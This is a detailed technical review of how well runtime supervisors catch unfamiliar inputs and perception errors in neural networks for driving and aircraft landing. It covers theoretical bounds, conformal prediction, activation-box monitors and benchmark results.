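| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance $d$ apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one varies smoothly within known limits | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
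| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a continuous distribution | Yes | No, even if the region has a known maximum size |

The result in the top row sets a stricter limit than Fang and colleagues had proved, and it disproves a conjecture from their earlier work. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning method can keep its expected error below $\pi(1-\pi)$ for every non-overlapping pair. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%. A supervisor that accepts everything has an error of 10%, so no method can guarantee an improvement of more than one percentage point.

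If unfamiliar inputs are known to lie more than $d$ from every training example, the supervisor can accept only inputs within $d$ of some training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, even with very little training data. More data only reduces the false alarms.

The number of examples this takes depends on how varied the familiar inputs are. Suppose they form $M$ equally common tight clusters, far apart. After $n$ training examples, the supervisor still rejects about $(1-1/M)^n$ of familiar inputs. With 5,000 examples, that is 0.7% if there are 1,000 clusters and 95% if there are 100,000. The developer can check the false-alarm rate on fresh familiar images and keep collecting examples until it is low enough, but cannot predict how many that will take.

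If the maximum size of the familiar region is known, a developer can calculate in advance how many balls of radius $d$ would cover it, but the number can be impractically large. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, covering a ball of diameter $4d$ takes at least $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, balls of radius $d$. Real images occupy far less of the space, but a developer would have to show how much less to justify a smaller number.

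The distance $d$ is a bigger problem for a safety case than the sample size, because assuming a value for it means making a claim about inputs that nobody has collected, and familiar data cannot test that claim. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. If so, a good benchmark score predicts performance on the road only where the inputs there have the same properties.

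### Detectors that measure something else

Popular detectors also have a more specific weakness, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Most of them use a classifier trained only to tell the familiar classes apart, and they don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Some instead measure the classifier's uncertainty, for example as one minus its highest output. Others measure how far the input's features, the classifier's internal values just before the output layer, lie from those of training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the training features vary in each direction.

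Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' because training had not required the network to separate them. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

They found the same problem in larger networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this unrealistic advantage, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might reduce it. Irrelevant features caused further errors. Keeping only the most useful feature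 directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Classifiers are often unsure about familiar photographs that contain several objects, and the detectors were poor at telling these from unfamiliar images (an AUROC of about 0.6). The classifiers were also confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three sets of unfamiliar images, with the detectors' thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

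Some of these mistakes are more serious for a supervisor than others. If the aim is to catch the network's errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, rejecting a photograph of several objects can be sensible, because a classifier may well mislabel it. A confident answer about a striped texture is a failure whether the aim is to catch errors or to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

Scaling up the network and its training data helped but did not solve the problem. On the hardest set, an uncertainty detector accepted 83% of unfamiliar images with a small network and 56% with a very large one trained on internet-scale data. Even with the large network, the linear classifier trained on both kinds of image had an error of more than 5%, and ordinary detectors did worse. Some networks improved because their earlier training had included the collection from which the "unfamiliar" images came.

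Other fixes had similar limits. Training a network to be uncertain about a sample of outliers improved detection on most datasets, but reduced the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. Li and colleagues tried adding a class for "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.

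A density model seems better suited to the task. It estimates $p_{in}(x)$, how probable an input is under the familiar distribution, and rejects improbable inputs. Li and colleagues object that this is only part of what is needed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)},$$

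and a density model supplies only $p_{in}(x)$. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model gives $-2$ and $2$ the same score. If both kinds are equally common, however, a value of 2 is about seven times more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar, while $-2$ is about 400 times more likely to be familiar.

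Their experiments showed the same mismatch. Deliberately worsening a density model of ImageNet features steadily improved its detection of unfamiliar images. An image generator trained on ImageNet did badly at detecting textures as unfamiliar, and could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them.

Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This requires some knowledge of that distribution, $p_{out}$, which the learner lacks in Fang and colleagues' problem. Representative examples of unfamiliar inputs could provide that knowledge, but Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to obtain them for autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

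### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about unfamiliar inputs by making a narrower claim. It turns a network's single answer into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, $1-\alpha$. The developer needs a trained network and a calibration set of $n$ further examples with known answers.

For each calibration example, the developer computes a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the true answer $y$ fits the network's output badly. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the system returns every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$. This set $C(X)$ satisfies

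$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Suppose a network draws boxes around runways, and the score is the furthest that the true runway extends beyond any side of the box. With 19 calibration images and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest score is 12 pixels, the system enlarges every new box by 12 pixels on each side. When a new image is ranked by score with the 19 calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The enlarged box contains the whole runway if the new image takes one of the lowest 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

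The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as the joint probability of the examples staying the same when their order changes. Independent examples from one distribution meet this condition, no matter how poorly the network performs. Images from a new kind of airport may not be exchangeable with the earlier examples, so the guarantee can fail when the inputs become unfamiliar.

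The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains, but a developer has only one calibration set. With 19 independent images, the threshold has about an 8% chance of covering fewer than 80% of future cases. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of case separately, so coverage in fog could be far below 90%, much as the pedestrian detector's average hid its misses at dusk. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, the only way to guarantee coverage for every individual input is to return every possible answer.

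Very small values of $\alpha$ require very large calibration sets, because the $k$-th smallest score exists only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$. An error probability of one in a billion therefore requires about a billion labelled examples, which is similar to the number of tests that failure-free testing would require.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to two detectors that draw a box around the runway. A later stage of the landing system crops the image to this box and searches for the runway's corners, so the box must contain the whole runway. The detectors scored 97% and 98% on a standard measure that requires only enough overlap between the box and the runway, but about 1% when the box also had to enclose the runway completely. Enlarging the boxes raised this to between 53%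 and 57%.

Zouzou and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 30% and divided it equally among the four sides of the box. This division is cautious, and the enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, against a guaranteed 70%. This shows that the method works, but the failure rate it allows is far higher than aviation accepts. A smaller $\alpha$ would strengthen the guarantee but enlarge the boxes, and the corner-finding stage becomes less accurate if the crop is too large.

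The guarantee can also exclude objects that the detector misses completely. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), enlarging the bounding boxes raised the share of detected signals they fully enclosed from 11% to about 90%, but these figures exclude signals the detector missed. If a detector finds 80% of signals and the enlarged boxes enclose 90% of those, the boxes enclose only 72% of all signals.

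A developer can calibrate a supervisor in the same way, by setting its threshold from the anomaly scores of familiar images. The proof then bounds how often the supervisor rejects a familiar input, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar one, because the calibration set contains no unfamiliar images.

### What boxes around internal values prove

Another kind of supervisor records the range of a network's internal values on the training data and rejects inputs that produce values outside it. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the training images through the network and collect the values at a layer near the output. For each class, they keep the images that the network classified correctly, group similar ones, and record every neuron's minimum and maximum within each group. Each group's ranges form a many-dimensional box. In operation, the supervisor accepts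 an answer only if the current values lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

In their two-neuron example, one class has a range of 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network predicts that class, the supervisor accepts the values (0.02, 0.30) and rejects (0.10, 0.30).

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the supervisor never rejects an example used to build the boxes. They also prove that if no further example of a known class could enlarge the boxes, every rejected input does not belong to the predicted class. A finite training set cannot show that this condition holds.

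Acceptance proves much less, because a box can include points unlike any training example. If the training values for two neurons all lie close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the box around them also includes (0, 1). Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a class's box need not belong to that class. To leave less empty space, they group similar examples and give each group its own box.

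In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) addresses false alarms caused by small changes, such as a shift in the light. For each training image, his method calculates bounds on the values that any disturbance up to a size $\Delta$ could produce, rather than recording only the values the image itself produces, and enlarges the boxes to contain them. The supervisor then provably never rejects an input within $\Delta$ of a training example. In a laboratory test on a small track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%.

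Cheng's proof makes rejections more trustworthy, but a supervisor that never rejected anything would also satisfy the theorem. Larger boxes can only add to the residual hazard.

### From a proof to an error rate

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose a standard that both methods can be held to. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible because the environment is uncertain, and ask instead for

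$$P(\text{err} \le \varepsilon) > 1-\delta,$$

where err is the probability of a wrong answer in actual operation, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small.

Conformal prediction can produce a statement of this form. In the runway example, the probability that the enlarged box fails to contain the runway is at most 20%, with about 92% confidence, but only if the calibration images come from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. "Error" also has a different meaning here, because a set of answers that includes both "pedestrian" and "background" counts as correct even though the car still has to decide whether to brake.

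The box theorems do not give an error rate for accepted answers. Bensalem and colleagues propose to add one by using boxes for the network's wrong answers as well as its correct ones, an idea developed in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021). The supervisor rejects an input that falls in a box of wrong answers. The developer estimates each box's error rate from the known examples inside it, then estimates how often future inputs will fall inside any box. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these estimates into one guarantee to future work.

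The estimates need fresh examples, because a box built only from correct answers contains no errors by construction. Under the zero-failure bound, each box needs its own long run of fresh examples without an error, and some boxes may receive inputs too rarely to provide one. An unfamiliar object can also produce values inside an existing box, as the dogs did in the example with the cats, and the error rate measured on familiar images does not apply to that object.

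## Experiments on telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones

Experiments can measure how often a given supervisor misses a given kind of unfamiliar image, which cannot be predicted from theory. The experimenter trains a network on one collection of images, which counts as familiar, and picks another collection to serve as outliers. The supervisor then computes an anomaly score for test images from both. Because the experimenter knows which collection each image came from, nobody has to judge the answers one by one, and testing tens of thousands of images is easy.

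### Reading the scores

In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues objected that researchers usually tested each supervisor on its own scenario with its own measure, so the results could not be compared. They proposed a fixed set of image collections and seven measures. Their first example was the softmax supervisor described earlier, whose anomaly score is one minus the network's highest output. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, and classified 91.9% of the test images correctly. For outliers, they used 10,000 photographs from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and shrank them to the same size.

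The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of familiar images rejected at every threshold. The AUROC is the area under this curve. The softmax supervisor had an AUROC of 0.857, so a randomly chosen outlier got a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar image about six times in seven.

However, the area covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and only the lowest would be usable in a car. At ten images a second, even a 5% false-alarm rate means a needless rejection every two seconds on average. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the supervisor caught only 28.4% of the outliers and accepted the other 7,160. To catch 95% of them, it would have had to reject about 57% of the familiar images, and to catch them all, it would have had to reject every familiar image.

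The experiment used equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, but outliers may be much rarer on the road. If one image in 1,000 is an outlier, then out of a million images, the supervisor at the 5% setting would reject 284 of the 1,000 outliers and about 50,000 familiar images. Fewer than one in 170 rejected images would be an outlier. The AUROC would still be 0.857, because it does not depend on how common outliers are.

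The risk-coverage curve takes the network's own answers into account. Coverage is the share of all images on which the supervisor accepts the answer, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their product is the residual hazard. Henriksson and colleagues counted every answer about an outlier as wrong, so without a supervisor the risk on their 20,000 images was about 54%. To restore the network's 91.9% accuracy on familiar images, the supervisor could accept only 22.6% of all images, or about 4,530, whereas a perfect supervisor could have accepted all 10,000 familiar ones. About 4,160 of the accepted answers were right, so the supervisor rejected some 5,030 of the network's 9,190 correct answers. The residual hazard was 1.8%, and the loss of availability was 25%.

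The risk did not fall to zero even at the strictest thresholds, because some of the network's most confident answers were wrong. Henriksson and colleagues note that the AUROC alone would not have shown this.

### What a perfect score supports

Henriksson and colleagues' other supervisor was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It also estimates how probable an image is given its training, and the anomaly score is high when that probability is low. They trained it on roughly 8,000 images of a sunny highway from a driving simulator and tested it on 787 more. They used two sets of outliers, the test images with fog added and 488 images of city streets. The AUROC was 1 for both.

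An AUROC of 1 means that at least one threshold separates the two collections perfectly. If a developer had fixed that threshold before the test, the zero-failure bound on the miss rate would be about 0.4% for fog and 0.6% for city streets. These bounds apply only to that fog and those streets in that simulator, and they assume that the images are independent. If the fog images came in runs of twenty nearly identical frames, they would count as only about 39 independent tests, and the bound would rise to about 7%.

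Adding fog to the test images isolates the fog's effect, since nothing else changes. But the foggy set then contains no new roads or traffic, and a simple measurement of contrast might have detected the fog just as well. The result also doesn't show how thin the fog can get before the supervisor starts to miss it.

Despite the two perfect scores, plots of the anomaly scores showed that the city streets were much harder to separate from the sunny highway than the fog was. The autoencoder was not supervising another network, so the test could not show whether fog or city streets would have caused such a network to give wrong answers. The proposed framework also includes real footage, with 75,000 outlier images of night driving and 60,000 of rain, but the paper gives results only for the simulated drives and the small photographs.

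### How training changes the supervisor

A supervisor that reads a network's output depends on how that network was trained. In work first presented in 2019, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, saved two networks at regular intervals during training and tested the supervisors on each version. The AUROC rose almost in a straight line with the network's accuracy. However, the most accurate versions also let more outliers through at very strict thresholds. These are the results for the softmax supervisor on one of the networks, again with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet:

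| Training method | Network accuracy | AUROC | Outliers caught at 5% false alarms | Outliers accepted when 95% of familiar images are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 26% | 15 in 10,000 |
| With altered copies of the images | 93.1% | 0.848 | 31% | 24 in 10,000 |
| The same, with a changing learning rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 42% | 49 in 10,000 |

(The paper's own table appears to have the heading of the last column swapped with a neighbouring one.)

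Henriksson and colleagues blame the increase in misses partly on overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training images and becomes overconfident about others. They think the last column is probably more important than the AUROC for a safety-critical application. That is debatable, because a car that rejected 95% of ordinary images could hardly drive.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study, covering four networks, three supervisors and three sets of outliers. It found that networks whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points could differ in AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20 on photographs of house numbers. The training results did not indicate which network would be easier to supervise.

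The most extreme case involved images of random noise. A supervisor called ODIN, which alters each image slightly before reading the network's confidence, scored 99.8 out of 100 on one network and 5.5 on another. A score of 5.5 is far worse than guessing and means the network was nearly always more confident about noise than about real photographs. This is another reason to retest a supervisor whenever the network is retrained.

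### Rejecting pixels on real roads

Rejecting a whole image may be too crude for a car. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) applied a supervisor to each pixel instead in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They used three networks that label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities. The supervisor used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the network's output for a pixel lay from its outputs for correctly labelled training pixels of the same class.

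They defined risk as one minus the overlap between the predicted and true areas, where overlap is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. As an example of a safety requirement, they assumed that risk must not exceed 15% and that the network must still label at least half of the pixels. The network that coped best with new places had these results:

| Test images | Risk with no rejections | Pixels still labelled at 15% risk |
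|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, cities not used in training | 19% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 25% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 31% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | 0.07% |

On familiar images, the supervisor reduced the risk while rejecting few pixels. On the American images, it could meet the risk limit only by rejecting almost all of them. When it kept half of the pixels, the risk was 28.6%, which is lower than 43% but nearly twice the limit. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that differences in camera angle and labelling rules explain some of the decline in performance.

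Even these results are optimistic, because the study set the range of thresholds separately for each image, from its smallest to its largest distance, which the paper describes as infeasible in operation. For one of the other networks, a stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk because the supervisor was removing correctly classified pixels and keeping misclassified ones.

Coverage also doesn't show which pixels were rejected. In a BDD100K image of 1280 by 720 pixels, a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high takes up about 0.1% of it. Rejecting all of the pedestrian's pixels would barely change the coverage, but the car would still need a fallback that treats the gap as a possible person.

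Henriksson's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, brings these studies together and argues that safety engineers can use the risk-coverage trade-off to set requirements for a network. The trade-off is more useful to them than an AUROC because they can derive a limit on wrong answers from a hazard analysis. But the risk-coverage curve describes only the test images.

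### Outliers that were not outliers

Some of the errors come from the test images. Tiny ImageNet contains animals and vehicles, as CIFAR-10 does, so a supervisor that correctly accepts a photograph of a familiar animal may be marked wrong. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet for its standard benchmark. The softmax supervisor's AUROC averaged 0.880 across the remaining images and another set of similar outliers. The network was different and more accurate, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.857, but overlap is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower score.

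The problem was worse in the outlier sets that researchers used with ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common sets. Of the images they could judge, 59.5% in the Places set and 57% in the Species set showed something from the 1,000 familiar classes. One supposed outlier was a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges, which are a familiar class, and the test counted this as a miss. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image.

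For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained a familiar object. Such contamination makes supervisors look worse than they are, which errs on the side of caution, but it also distorts comparisons because it penalises better networks more. Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 outliers that they checked one by one.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a different kind of contamination in a test on scanned documents from a standard benchmark. A detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The supposed outliers were memos, but both the network's training data and the detector's examples of familiar documents also included memos. The detector was therefore right to treat them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911.

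Balachandran then developed a test for such leaks and applied it to 24 standard pairings of familiar images and outliers. The test flagged only one pairing, which Balachandran attributes to the two collections being hard to tell apart rather than to a leak. The leak was therefore a mistake in one way of splitting a document benchmark, and the standard image benchmarks do not appear to share it.

### Where the benchmarks stand

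Even on clean test images, the ranking of methods depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found that none was consistently best. Several that did very well on ImageNet were less competitive on CIFAR-10, and the reverse also happened.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) varied the familiar images instead of the outliers. It tested seven detectors on 17 collections of familiar images. The detectors were built on vision-language models, which match images to written class names. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every detector also accepted more than 80% of the outliers for at least one collection.

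They trace the reversals to what each detector measures. MaxLogit uses how strongly the image matches the closest class name, while MCM uses how far that match stands out from the others. When bird species were the familiar classes, MaxLogit accepted 2% of outliers as familiar and MCM accepted 23%. On ImageNet, MCM did better. The effect can be even stronger in other fields. *SABRE* (2026) reports that detectors that lead on natural photographs fell below chance on images of tissue.

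One answer is to test on many more datasets. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) recommends at least 200 where computing resources allow, while the ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has five sets of outliers.

The choice of outliers matters even when the network and the familiar images stay the same. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, paired a leading ImageNet classifier with 21 detectors and reported the best detector for each outlier set. With 95% of familiar images passing, it accepted 1.2% of the outliers in a set of plant photographs, 16.9% in NINCO and 48.2% in the hardest of the older sets. On a new set of 655 images, it accepted 65%. (Some papers use the name of this measure, FPR95, for the reverse: the share of familiar images rejected when the supervisor catches 95% of outliers.)

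The new images came from ImageNet. Human checkers had originally accepted them as members of the 1,000 classes, but a later review found that they belonged to none of them. One was a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". Because people had already mislabeled these images, 65%, like 1.2%, is not an estimate of the miss rate on the road. Choosing the best detector separately for each set also makes the results look better than they would in practice, since a developer has to choose one before knowing which outliers will appear.

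### Outliers nobody chose

Rozumnyi and colleagues also showed how much it helps to know the outliers in advance. They gave vision-language models the names of possible outliers along with those of the familiar classes. When another AI model generated the outlier names by suggesting about 20 lookalikes for each familiar class, about 51% of the outliers still got through at best. When the list contained the correct names of the outliers in the test, that fell to 6%. The model could already tell most of these images apart, but only when given the correct names, and according to the theory, a supervisor lacks this knowledge of the unfamiliar distribution.

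A larger collection of outliers does not remove this difficulty. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the 64 classes in NINCO to be varied and hard, and they state that there is no way to sample randomly from the concepts a system might encounter in use. Without random sampling, the zero-failure bound can apply only to the miss rate on new images of the kinds tested.

Averages over the chosen classes can also hide poor results on individual classes. The detector with the best average on NINCO accepted as familiar 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the network tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the photographs of doughnuts, which the network confused with bagels.

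Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore added 17 simple artificial tests, including images that are entirely black, white or grey. Three detectors that did well on natural photographs, two of them using the Mahalanobis distance, each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On some networks, at least two of the three accepted every black image. A blocked or broken camera can produce a black image, so an engineer has a definite reason to reject or repair a supervisor that fails this test. A supervisor that passes all 17 tests may still accept other unfamiliar things on the road.

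## Experiments on catching the network's own mistakes

A supervisor that recognises unfamiliar images helps only if those are the images the network gets wrong. Researchers can test this on labelled images by counting how many of the network's errors the supervisor rejects.

### What a perfect outlier detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They knew which test images were outliers, so they could simulate a supervisor that rejected exactly those. They paired three collections of small familiar images with nine sets of outliers each. Three of the nine sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They used two networks for each pairing, which gave 54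 tests.

The network's answer about a new kind of object is always wrong, so the detector works best on these outliers. But in most of those tests it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because it accepted every familiar image, including the ones the network got wrong. It missed more errors on the altered and attacked images and also rejected many correct answers.

The accuracy figures for one of the networks show how this happens. It got 6.3% of ordinary images wrong and 44.8% of images at the brightness used in the tests. Given 10,000 images of each kind, the perfect detector rejects all the bright ones, which removes 4,480 errors and 5,520 correct answers. It accepts all the ordinary images, including the 630 that the network gets wrong. The accepted answers are therefore wrong 6.3% of the time, the same rate as if the car had met only ordinary images and had no supervisor.

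The share of errors caught also depends on how many outliers the experimenter includes. A perfect outlier detector catches 94% of this network's errors when half of the images show new objects, but about 14% when only one image in 100 does, because most of the errors are then on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real supervisors, and the ranking depended on whether they were scored on catching the network's errors or on catching outliers. The box method of Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not lead at catching outliers. A developer who chose a supervisor by its outlier score could therefore pick one that catches fewer of the network's errors. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues write that supervisors that use only the network's output seem worse at detecting real errors than at detecting outliers.

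An easy part of the remedy is to fit the supervisor only to training images that the network classifies correctly. Developers usually use all the training images, but one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, a simple box supervisor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%. Even then, about a third of the answers it rejected were correct.

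### Measuring what a supervisor adds

Much of the same team had already proposed a common set of measures. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start from what happens after each answer. Let $R^S$ be the safety that follows from an answer and $R^M$ the progress of the mission. Write $f$ for the network alone, $(f,m)$ for the network with its supervisor, and $f^*$ for perfect perception. Averaging over the operational profile gives

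$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= E\big[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big],\\
\text{residual hazard} &= E\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big],\\
\text{availability cost} &= E\big[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big].
\end{aligned}$$

In practice, nobody can calculate everything that follows from an answer, so most studies use a simple version in which all errors are equally serious. For $n$ test images, the measures are then

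$$SG = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n},\qquad RH = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n},\qquad AC = \frac{\text{right and rejected}}{n}.$$

The last two are the residual hazard and availability cost used so far. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, which the supervisor cannot change.

A supervisor can bring the residual hazard to zero by rejecting everything, so it also matters how often the accepted answers are wrong (the risk in a risk-coverage curve):

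$$\text{error rate among accepted answers} = \frac{RH}{1 - SG - AC}.$$

The baseline is to reject images at random, which lowers the residual hazard in proportion to the number rejected but does not change the error rate among accepted answers. A supervisor that does not reduce this rate only makes the system answer less often.

One of Guerin and colleagues' examples fails this test. Their network was wrong on 32.5% of a set of images, some with altered lighting. A supervisor that read the network's internal features had a safety gain of 7.4% and an availability cost of 15.4%. It accepted 77.2% of the images, and the network was still wrong on 32.5% of those. A supervisor that used features from a separate autoencoder reduced the error rate on accepted images to 27%, but rejected almost half of the images.

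### Three supervisors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in a picture taken during landing. They trained a small, fast detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Each test image contained one runway. They counted an answer as correct only if the detector's box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, measured as in the pixel experiments, and the detector drew no false boxes. By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

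They added one supervisor of each of their three kinds:

- The ODD supervisor applies the written limits on position and angle. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway along its track, and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side. It is a conventional guard, and it relies on other sensors to supply these values.
- The OOD supervisor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
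- The feature supervisor applies the box method to the network's internal values, using only correct detections from training.

Dario and colleagues report the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The other columns follow from those figures.

| Supervisor | Safety gain | Gain from rejecting as many images at random | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Wrong among accepted |
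|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 4.1% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Features | 4.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

With all three supervisors, the residual hazard falls by almost half, from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the system also rejects 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have reduced the hazard to 12.0%. More than one in six of the answers it accepts are wrong.

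The OOD supervisor alone does little better than chance. It rejected about 422 images, of which 91 were errors. Rejecting 422 at random would have caught about 85, and the difference of six could easily be luck. Only the feature supervisor has a clear advantage over random rejection, catching about 88 errors where random rejection would have caught 47. Adding the other two supervisors reduces the error rate among accepted answers by less than half a percentage point.

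Another purpose of the ODD supervisor is to keep the system within conditions that somebody has analysed. It can do this reliably even if it catches few errors. In this test, the network was wrong on 22.4% of the images outside the written limits and 19.6% of those inside, so a wrong answer was only slightly less likely within the limits.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the supervisors are complementary, because the combined safety gain of 9.7% is close to the sum of the separate gains, 12.7%. But three supervisors that rejected the same shares of images at random, independently of one another, would keep 85% of the sum of their separate gains, more than the 76% that the real ones kept. The combined gain is close to the sum mainly because the supervisors rejected different images, whether or not the network was wrong about them.

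The feature supervisor may also have a blind spot. It checks the values behind each box that the network draws, so a missed runway with no box gives it nothing to check. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct. Together, these figures imply that it drew no box at all on at least 220 of the test images, about half as many as the total number of errors. (They also imply that at least 21.9% of the images were wrong, so the 20.2% must come from a slightly different calculation.)

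### When rejecting everything looks like success

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The OOD supervisor had a residual hazard of zero in six of the 15 tests, but it rejected every image in five of those and 99.8% of the images in the sixth.

That may be the right response to images ruined by noise, which the network got wrong 82% of the time. It is less clearly right for medium fog, which raised the network's error rate only from 20% to 26%, yet the supervisor rejected 79% of those images.

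| Damage to the images | Wrong with no supervisor | Accepted by OOD supervisor | Wrong among those | Accepted by feature supervisor | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26% | 21% | 29% | 86% | 24% |
| Strong frosted-glass blur | 41% | 28% | 44% | 81% | 40% |
| Strong defocus blur | 62% | 0% | – | 72% | 68% |
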